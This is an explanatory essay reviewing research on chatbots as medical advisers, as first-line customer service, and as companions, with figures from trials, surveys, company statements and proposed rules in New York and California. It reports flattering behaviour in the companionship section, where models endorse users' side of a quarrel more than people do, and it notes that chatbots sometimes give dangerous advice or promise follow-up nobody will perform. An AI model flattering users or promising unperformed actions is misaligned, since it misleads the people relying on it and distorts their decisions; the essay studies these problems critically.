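In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine falling ill and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

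The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

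| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people without a chatbot did better at naming a condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care.

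When people described the case in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations. The researchers read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later.

The second breakdown came after the models had answered. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

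Some of the advice was also dangerous. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that someone else had received the opposite advice.

The models' scores without users are a little inflated, because the researchers gave them a complete case written by doctors, which real patients don't have. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache would have more reason to persist and could answer questions the scenario didn't cover, but might be too frightened to read carefully.

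Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. In some scenarios, people using the models scored below 20%, even though the models scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

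### Would newer models do better?

The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from 2026. The research team argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions "suggest the same problems remain". Tests without users can't settle whether they do. For example, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the recommendations of a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, but not what people did with them.

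A much larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people to compare a chatbot with an ordinary internet search. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't seem to have appeared.

The first half of the exchange may improve, because a chatbot can ask for what the user has left out. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a chatbot designed to do this. In a comparison involving 130 people, participants preferred it to the model it was built from and found its answers more helpful and better tailored to them. These findings don't show that participants made better decisions, and they don't address the second breakdown, in which the right condition is on the screen but the user picks another.

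### Readers can barely tell right answers from wrong ones

A model often has some internal indication that its answer is doubtful, but the reader usually sees only the prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information people miss. In total, they showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with the models' explanations. Each person judged how likely each of 40 answers was to be right. The researchers compared these judgements with the probability the model assigned to its answer.

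In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. People who read the standard explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. Readers seem to mistake length for competence, as they do other features of fluent text. A deployer who asks a chatbot for fuller answers may make its errors more convincing without making them easier to find.

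These participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Doctors and automation bias

Experts are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when their own knowledge or other evidence should have stopped them. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group saw error-free suggestions, while the other saw suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors.

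The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model. Those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

These physicians could choose whether to use the AI, and they had more training in its weaknesses than most professionals get. Still, the trial was small, and it had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but not enough. The trial also compared flawed advice with error-free advice. That comparison shows how much the errors hurt the physicians' performance, but not whether the physicians would have done better without AI, which depends on how often a real system is wrong.

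### Why a human reviewer misses rare errors

Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. A reviewer reads them all, catches 60% of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones. She stops 30 of the 50 errors and lets 20 through. She also rejects about 48 of the 950 correct answers, so most of the answers she rejects are correct.

This is still useful. Of the answers that go out, about 2.2% are wrong instead of 5%. But the same reviewer looks worse as the chatbot gets better:

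| Answers that are wrong | Errors caught per 1,000 | Errors missed | Good answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 40 | 75% |
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 48 | 39% |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 50 | 11% |
| 0.1% | under 1 | under 1 | 50 | 1% |

If each answer takes three minutes to check, the whole batch takes the reviewer 50 hours. If 5% of the answers are wrong, she works an hour and 40 minutes for each error she catches. If 1% are wrong, she works more than eight hours for each error caught and rejects about eight good answers for every bad one. A manager who sees that ratio will be tempted to tell her to hurry up or be less strict, and either would lower the share of errors she catches.

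The table assumes that this share stays at 60%, which is probably too optimistic, because people get worse at finding things when those things are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for a tool in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. The experiment used pictures rather than prose, but a reviewer who has just approved 200 good answers also has reason to expect that the next one will be fine.

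Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the two made their mistakes independently. In that case, only eight of the 50 errors would get past both, and the two would reject about 93 good answers between them. But some fluent errors are harder to spot than others. An invented deadline that sounds right to one reviewer will probably sound right to the other, so more than eight errors would get through.

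A review process is also hard to judge by what its reviewers report. In a study at one hospital, Google's chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched every chat. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a chat on the preset safety grounds, and that they corrected or added to as many as six. These results are encouraging, but they leave out any errors the physicians missed. The study also had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. Few services could afford to have a physician watch every conversation.

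### General disclaimers

Most chatbots display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either that line alone or a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some cards concerned health specifically, and some participants also read about why models make such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and answered questions about their attitudes.

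The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, an effect of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards reduced trust further. Explaining how the errors arise made no clear difference.

But people who had seen the cards were no more confident about when to use a chatbot. They rated their confidence at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for those who had seen only the one-line disclaimer, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew more about AI gained confidence from the cards, while those who enjoyed analytical thinking less lost some.

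Lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted the answers too much, and it applies to good answers as much as bad ones. The experiment did not measure whether anyone caught an error. Everyone saw at least the usual disclaimer, so the experiment also can't show whether that disclaimer is better than none. It does suggest that making a general warning longer and more vivid will make users more suspicious, but won't necessarily help them know which answers to check.

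### Doubt about a particular answer

A warning attached to one answer gives the reader something more specific to act on. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. Some had no AI, and the rest also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that got half of the questions wrong. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

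| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 72.8% |
| AI with doubt in general terms | 67.9% |
| AI without any doubt | 63.9% |

The improvement was statistically significant for first-person doubt but not for general wording. The researchers had added the expressions of doubt at random, so the doubt didn't show which answers were wrong. It helped by making people more careful. Among people in the first-person group, accuracy on questions the AI got wrong was 52% when the answer expressed doubt and 44% when it didn't. On questions the AI got right, doubt lowered accuracy only from 92% to 89%.

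Access to the AI did harm mainly because it replaced people's own research. Of those without it, 93% searched the internet for a typical question, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. The AI raised people's accuracy by about 11 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 32 when it was wrong. If those effects held, an AI would have to be right about 75% of the time before people were better off with it. Many current systems would exceed that accuracy on ordinary questions, so the ranking in the table does not necessarily apply to them.

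People rely more on answers that sound confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time. But a model's wording may have little to do with its accuracy, a mismatch that *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* describes as stark.

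Steyvers and colleagues collected people's reactions to explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then selected the cases in which the phrase matched the model's own probability. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. Doubt is more useful to someone who can look the matter up, as the participants in the search engine experiment could, or ask a person who knows.

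Even a system that reported its confidence honestly would sometimes doubt correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions. On the same measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, most results were between 70% and 85%. At that level, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its correct answers. A chatbot that expressed doubt that readily would often warn people about good answers, and they would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

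Deployers may also have a commercial reason to avoid expressing doubt. People who saw the first-person version were less inclined to use the search engine again, even though that version had helped them get more answers right.

### Sources beside the answer

Sources let a reader check a claim instead of judging it by its tone. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The links made people less likely to accept its wrong answers. Without links, adding an explanation raised agreement with its correct answers from 67% to 78%.

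The same researchers had earlier watched a small group of people use ChatGPT. People gave the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. But in four of the 30 cases where people checked, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

The links in the experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot can't guarantee. Fan and colleagues found that even a real source often doesn't support the claim beside it. People also have to open the links, and in the experiment with the fictional search engine, participants clicked on one for only about a third of the questions. Some seem to have checked the AI's answer against the link's title, and one wrote that if the title gave the same answer, "I assumed it was the right answer".

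An explanation can also reveal an error. The fictional AI answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer. But a consistent explanation is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because the other nine explanations for wrong answers were consistent too.

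### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing an answer stops people from thinking or searching, one remedy is to make them do so before they see it. Researchers call measures that interrupt quick acceptance "cognitive forcing". For example, a doctor might have to record a diagnosis before seeing the program's. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier work that such measures can reduce overreliance, but that the effect varies with the task and the user.

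In the trial Lin describes, doctors and an AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then summarized where the two assessments differed. Encouragingly, these doctors did better than those using conventional resources, but the summary may have helped them as much as committing to their own assessment first.

Asking reviewers to judge independently first gives an organisation a useful record. If a reviewer writes down her own answer to a sample of questions before she sees the chatbot's, the organisation can count how often the two answers differ and find out which was right. Approvals alone don't give it the information to make this comparison.

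Asking people for their own answer before they see the system's takes time, however, and requires someone who can form a judgement. It suits a benefits adviser, who can say what she thinks the rule is before she looks at the screen. A customer asking about a bereavement fare can only guess, so asking him first would annoy him without protecting him.

### When people and AI do better together

Access to AI can help people a great deal. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with the model were right and none of those without it were. But this comparison can't show whether the students improved on what the model would have done alone.

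Combinations often fail that harder test. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Results were better for creating content than for making decisions, and tended to be better where people alone outperformed the AI. The first two rows of this table come from experiments in their review, and the third from Kim and colleagues.

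| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Medical questions, with no doubt expressed | 74% | 50% | 64% |

In the bird task, people knew enough to overrule the AI when it was wrong and accept its help when it was right. In the hotel review task, they too often overruled it when it was right. On the medical questions, being better than the AI wasn't enough to ensure people used it well, because those who saw its answers mostly stopped doing the searches that had made them better.

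Most of these experiments used older systems, and as models improve there will be fewer tasks on which an unaided person does better overall. A reviewer can still contribute if she has information the model lacks, such as the current refund policy or what the customer said by phone yesterday. A reviewer who has only the chatbot's answer and no time to look anything up is in much the same position as the participants who could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

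## What changes when a chatbot becomes the first contact with a service?

Companies, public offices and health services increasingly let a chatbot answer first, and some make it hard to reach a person. Usually no one reviews what a company's chatbot tells a customer, so the customer loses that check, along with several other things that staff at the desk used to do.

### What the person at the desk does

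Suppose a tenant asks a housing office how to end his lease early. A clerk who asks why may learn that he has lost his job, and tell him about help with the rent that he didn't know existed. A current chatbot could also ask why, but if the office tests it only for short, correct answers, it will probably explain how to end the lease without asking.

Staff also make exceptions, such as accepting a late form from someone who was in hospital. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that front-line workers effectively make policy because they have to decide the cases that written rules don't settle. A company can let a chatbot approve refunds up to a set amount, but giving it open-ended discretion is risky because people would soon learn which stories work. Lipsky also saw that overworked staff use their discretion to ration attention and favour some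 clients over others. A program that applies one rule to everybody avoids some of that.

A clerk who says "I'll look into it and call you on Thursday" has taken on the problem. A chatbot can produce the same sentence even if no one at the company is going to look into it or call. The company may still be liable, as Air Canada was to Moffatt, but a tribunal's order a year later helps the customer much less than having someone work on the problem now.

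Front-line staff also pass complaints upward. A clerk who hears the same complaint five times in a morning will probably mention it to her manager. A chatbot's logs record every conversation, so they could show repeated complaints more reliably than her memory, but only if somebody looks for them.

Plenty of human staff can't do these things either. Many call centre workers follow a script, have no power to approve a refund and never meet the people who write the policy. When a chatbot replaces these workers, customers may lose very little.

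### Why "closed" does not mean "solved"

Companies often judge a support chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching an employee. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, points out that a customer who gives up after the third irrelevant answer counts the same as one whose problem is solved.

The invented figures below compare two versions of a chatbot, one where the option to reach a person is hard for customers to find and one where it is easy to find.

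| Of 1,000 customers | Exit hard to find | Exit easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 550 | 540 |
| Customer accepts a wrong answer | 50 | 30 |
| Customer gives up | 200 | 30 |
| Employee solves the problem | 180 | 360 |
| Employee fails to solve it | 20 | 40 |
| **Closed without an employee** | **80%** | **60%** |
| **Solved** | **73%** | **90%** |

A manager who sees only the containment rate will prefer the first version, which may also look faster because people who give up tend to have short conversations. If each conversation with an employee costs $7, the second version costs $1,400 more and solves 170 more problems, or about $8 for each extra one. That would be a cheap way to get a customer an $880 refund, but the company would be paying for the customer's benefit.

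Other common measures also have gaps. Satisfaction surveys miss most people who left in frustration, and a fluent wrong answer can earn a high rating. Moffatt had good reason to think the refund advice was helpful when he received it. Counting customers who come back within a few days is better, but it misses those who gave up and those who haven't yet discovered the answer was wrong. To find out whether a refund problem was solved, a company has to check whether the customer was owed the money and whether it arrived.

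Whether customers who turn to a chatbot get their problem resolved also depends on the type of problem. Brinsa reports that New York City's consumer department cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, which put the resolution rate for these customers at 58% for returns and cancellations but only 17% for billing disputes. Most of those chatbots probably predate today's language models, so the percentages are out of date. The gap may last longer, because a return follows a standard procedure, while a dispute needs someone with the authority to decide that the company was wrong.

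### The best evidence comes from assisted staff

In the best-known study of AI in customer service, a human agent handled every conversation. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced a tool that suggested replies. Only the agents saw the suggestions, and they could edit or ignore them. Because agents got the tool at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

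Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents worked faster and the quality of their work improved, while the most experienced agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom saw but came up often enough in the company's records for the model to learn from them.

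That is good evidence for giving staff an assistant, at least in one company with an early model. It provides little evidence about replacing the staff, although people sometimes cite it for that. The agents ignored most of the suggestions, and nobody knows what would have happened if those had gone straight to customers. The tool had also learned from the company's best agents, and a company that replaces its agents will have fewer new examples to train the tool on when its products change.

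In a randomised experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines. For some applicants, an AI voice system replaced the recruiter in the first interview. These applicants received 12% more job offers and were more likely to still be in the job a month later. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. So a machine can do well as the first contact, though here its task was to collect information in a structured conversation, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

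As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable field experiment on full replacement in customer service. The public evidence is mostly what companies have said about their own systems.

### Two companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched human agents on customer satisfaction. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. These are better measures than containment, though Klarna chose and reported them itself.

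In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept the assistant, and later that year it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Siemiatkowski gave no figures for the drop in quality, so outsiders can't tell how large it was or why the earlier measures had missed it.

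In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs, admitting that its assessment had not "adequately considered all relevant business considerations". The episode shows that the bank misjudged how much work would be left for people, but it isn't evidence that the voice bot gave bad answers.

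Managers who cut staff time in proportion to the calls a chatbot handles can easily cut too much, because chatbots tend to take the easy questions first. Suppose a service gets 600 easy calls that take four minutes each and 400 hard ones that take twelve. A chatbot that handles every easy call removes 60% of the calls but only a third of the work, 2,400 of 7,200 minutes. If the manager cuts staff time by 60%, the remaining employees have 2,880 minutes for 4,800 minutes of calls, and the customers the chatbot couldn't help wait longer.

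### Who pays, and who gets through for the first time

People with unusual cases are the most likely to end up in that queue, and people with little time suffer more from it. Brinsa notes that someone with a free afternoon can keep trying, while someone fitting a refund dispute into a lunch break gives up. He describes an anonymous comment to New York's rule-makers from a pharmacy customer who had to yell at an AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message about a prescription. The customer hadn't insisted on speaking to a person. This is a single anecdote, but it describes a problem that the pharmacy's containment rate would not show.

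An automated system can make a service easier or harder to use, depending on a person's disability or language. A voice system may fail to recognize the words of someone with a speech impairment, while a deaf customer may much prefer a chat window to a telephone line. People writing in a second language may get worse answers, as New York's auditors warned about MyCity. But Klarna's assistant could chat in more than 35 languages at any hour, which few small teams of employees could match.

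It also matters whether people could reach anyone before the chatbot. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the US tax agency, reported that the agency received about 282 million calls in the 2021 fiscal year and its staff answered 11% of them, so for most of those callers the alternative to a machine was no answer.

Some of the best evidence that these chatbots can help comes from mental health services in England. Johanna Habicht and colleagues (2024) studied a chatbot that helped people refer themselves for talking therapy and collected information for the clinicians who would assess them. Referrals rose by 15% in services that adopted it, compared with 6% in similar services that didn't, and the increase was larger among several minority groups, including Black and Asian patients. Some patients said they found it easier because no person was involved. Unlike many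 customer service chatbots, this one made it easier to reach a person. However, the services were not chosen at random, several of the researchers worked for the chatbot's maker, and a referral doesn't guarantee treatment.

### New York's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule against what it calls "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps redirecting people without helping them. The rule would apply to any company doing business in the city if technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that it would therefore cover old phone menus as well as AI chatbots. The rule relies on a law about the sale of consumer goods and services,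 so it apparently would not cover a free public chatbot like MyCity.

Under the rule, companies would have to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a person, and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". According to Brinsa, promising customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably giving people irrelevant or erroneous information would count as a deceptive and unconscionable practice. So a company could break the rule without intending to, if its chatbot made enough mistakes.

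Brinsa's detailed account shows that the proposal is weaker than the right to talk to a person described in news coverage. If a company offers no route to a person, the city presumes that it is breaking the rule, and the company can try to prove otherwise. The route should take a single step, such as pressing 0, and put the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. When nobody is available or the queue is too long, the company can offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form or a callback by a stated time. The pharmacy customer would get the voicemail but might not get to talk to a person.

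At least once a year, companies would also have to count how many conversations their systems resolved without a transfer, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second number is a useful check on the first. Both depend on what a company counts as "resolved". If every closed chat qualifies, the first number is the same as the containment rate. On his site Chatbots Behaving Badly, Brinsa adds that the required logs wouldn't show whether an employee then corrected the charge or returned the call.

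Another clause, which applies well beyond customer service, would make reliance on a technology no defence to breaking any rule the department enforces. A company in New York could then not blame its chatbot for a false statement, as Air Canada tried to do.

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The department had scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and Commissioner Samuel Levine said the start date would depend on how many comments the department received. Companies would then have a transition period.

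Business groups had already objected to a separate set of AI bills before the City Council. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that broad definitions of terms like "chatbot" could capture routine customer service tools, and that businesses can't plan for standards that don't exist yet. The first objection is weaker against the consumer rule, since a badly designed phone menu can trap a customer as thoroughly as a language model can. The second is fairer, because "reasonable and timely" leaves companies guessing how long they may keep a customer waiting.

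### California's fifteen minutes

California's standard is more definite. New York City called its proposal the first of its kind in the country, but three weeks earlier *Customer Service Wait Times* (Lee, 2026) had reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed AB 1609, a law on access to human customer service. The table compares the law's main terms, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit summarises them, with those of New York's proposal. The penalty comes from GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) and the start date from Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

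| | New York City | California |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed in October 2026 | Signed, and applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Companies covered | Any doing business in the city | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Reaching a person | One step to join a queue, or an alternative such as a callback | A feature on the website for requesting a person during business hours |
| Time allowed | "Reasonable and timely" | A good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
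| Penalty | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 for each further violation, plus restitution | Up to $10,000 |

The California bill originally required that customers be able to reach a person within five minutes, according to the office of its author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026). Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) accepted that customers struggle to reach people but called that limit too rigid, and argued that chatbots help companies handle swings in demand. When a storm cancels hundreds of flights, an airline can meet a five-minute limit only if it employs enough people for its busiest day of the year.

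The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, kept opposing the bill after legislators extended the limit to 15 minutes. In April, CalChamber (2026) predicted "massive costs" that would affect prices and service quality. By June, it was asking legislators to drop the "arbitrary time clocks", to let companies provide human help by chat or email as well as by phone, and to let them use automated systems first. The option of an appointment partly addresses these concerns. The bill's sponsor, a communications workers' union, also had an interest in the outcome.

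California's deadline is easier to enforce, but it leaves out most companies. New York's rule would cover a small shop with a bad phone menu, and the shop could comply cheaply by calling people back. A company could meet both standards with an employee who answers promptly but has no power to solve the problem. Moffatt reached an employee who agreed with him, but that did not get him his refund. Neither approach has been in force long enough to show whether customers get more problems solved.

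## What happens when people turn to chatbots for company and personal advice before other people?

Many people now tell a chatbot about a quarrel or a bad week before they tell anyone they know. They make this choice themselves, whereas in customer service the company decides whether a chatbot answers first. ELIZA's users confided in a program in the 1960s, but few people had access to it.

### How many people do this?

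*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of everyone surveyed, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of the users chose general-purpose products such as ChatGPT over apps designed for companionship. In a May 2026 US survey, 27% of adult internet users had used a language model for some kind of companionship in the previous six months (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026).

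Stokel-Walker cites polling by the charity Mental Health UK in which 37% of British adults had used a chatbot for mental health support, rising to 64% of those aged 25 to 34. He also cites an American study from late 2025 in which one in eight adolescents turned to AI when they felt sad, angry or nervous.

These surveys count anyone who has done it, even once. Usage records suggest that it is a small part of what people use chatbots for. A 2025 study by OpenAI and the economist David Deming found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. But people were sending 18 billion messages a week at the time, so that share comes to about 340 million a week.

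In a survey published by the price comparison company Uswitch in August 2026, 17% of UK adults, and 35% of those under 35, said they had told AI something they had never told another person (Advanced Television, *Research*, 2026). These figures are rough, because Uswitch is a business seeking publicity and respondents were describing their own behaviour. They also can't show whether people would otherwise have told a friend or kept the secret.

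### Why is it easier to tell a machine?

People gave Uswitch sensible reasons for turning to chatbots. They said a chatbot is always available (22%), is private and anonymous (20%), and won't judge them (18%), and 12% didn't want to burden the people in their lives. Someone worried at three in the morning may have nobody else to ask.

The advice can also be good. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes an experiment that used 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns. Participants rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, empathetic and helpful than the columnists', but said they would still prefer a human for their own problems.

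Conversations with chatbots are less private than people think. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pointed out that conversations with ChatGPT don't have the legal protection that conversations with a doctor do, so a court could make the company hand them over.

Bertina and Shakeri call the relationship "advisory intimacy without a subject". The user feels understood by an adviser, but no one is there to answer for the advice. They overstate this a little, since a company can still be liable for what its chatbot tells people. The difference from a human adviser matters more in everyday life. A friend who hears that you have stopped eating can bring dinner, and may remember that you said the same thing before your last breakdown. A chatbot can draw on what you have typed and perhaps what it has stored from earlier conversations, but it has no duty to act on any of it.

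A chatbot gets only one side of a quarrel, and its training on human approval makes it likely to agree with that side. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a conflict with an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the agreeable answers as better, so a developer who relied on users' ratings would have an incentive to make models even more agreeable.

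People act on the personal advice chatbots give them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which participants talked to an AI for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Three quarters of them later said they had followed its advice, but they ended up no better off than people who had chatted with it about their hobbies.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

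The best evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in different ways and measured their loneliness before and after on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How people spent 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
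| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, while the change after YouTube could be due to chance. But the person was a stranger recruited on the same website, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. The groups were also small, with 37 to 58 people in each.

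In a longer experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. A comparison group, who only reported how lonely they felt each day, also became less lonely as the week went on. The chatbot gave people some relief each day, but the study doesn't show that the relief accumulated.

The researchers then compared two chatbots built on the same model to test what produced the effect. The one told to be caring and friendly reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal assistant reduced it by 2.1. Most of the difference was associated with how far people felt heard. They knew they were talking to a program, so feeling heard evidently doesn't require believing that a person is listening.

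### Trials that lasted for weeks

Feeling better after a conversation may not make someone less lonely two weeks later. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. Students were in a better mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. But at the end of the trial, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, and chatting with Sam was no better than journaling at reducing loneliness.

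This fits with the earlier results if a chatbot lifts people's spirits for a while without changing how connected they are to others. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to offer support in return when texting a person. Li suspects that giving support helps people feel they matter. The students had plenty of potential friends nearby, and the researchers note that a chatbot might do more for isolated older people.

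Two other trials also found no lasting benefit. In one, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect, good or bad, on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

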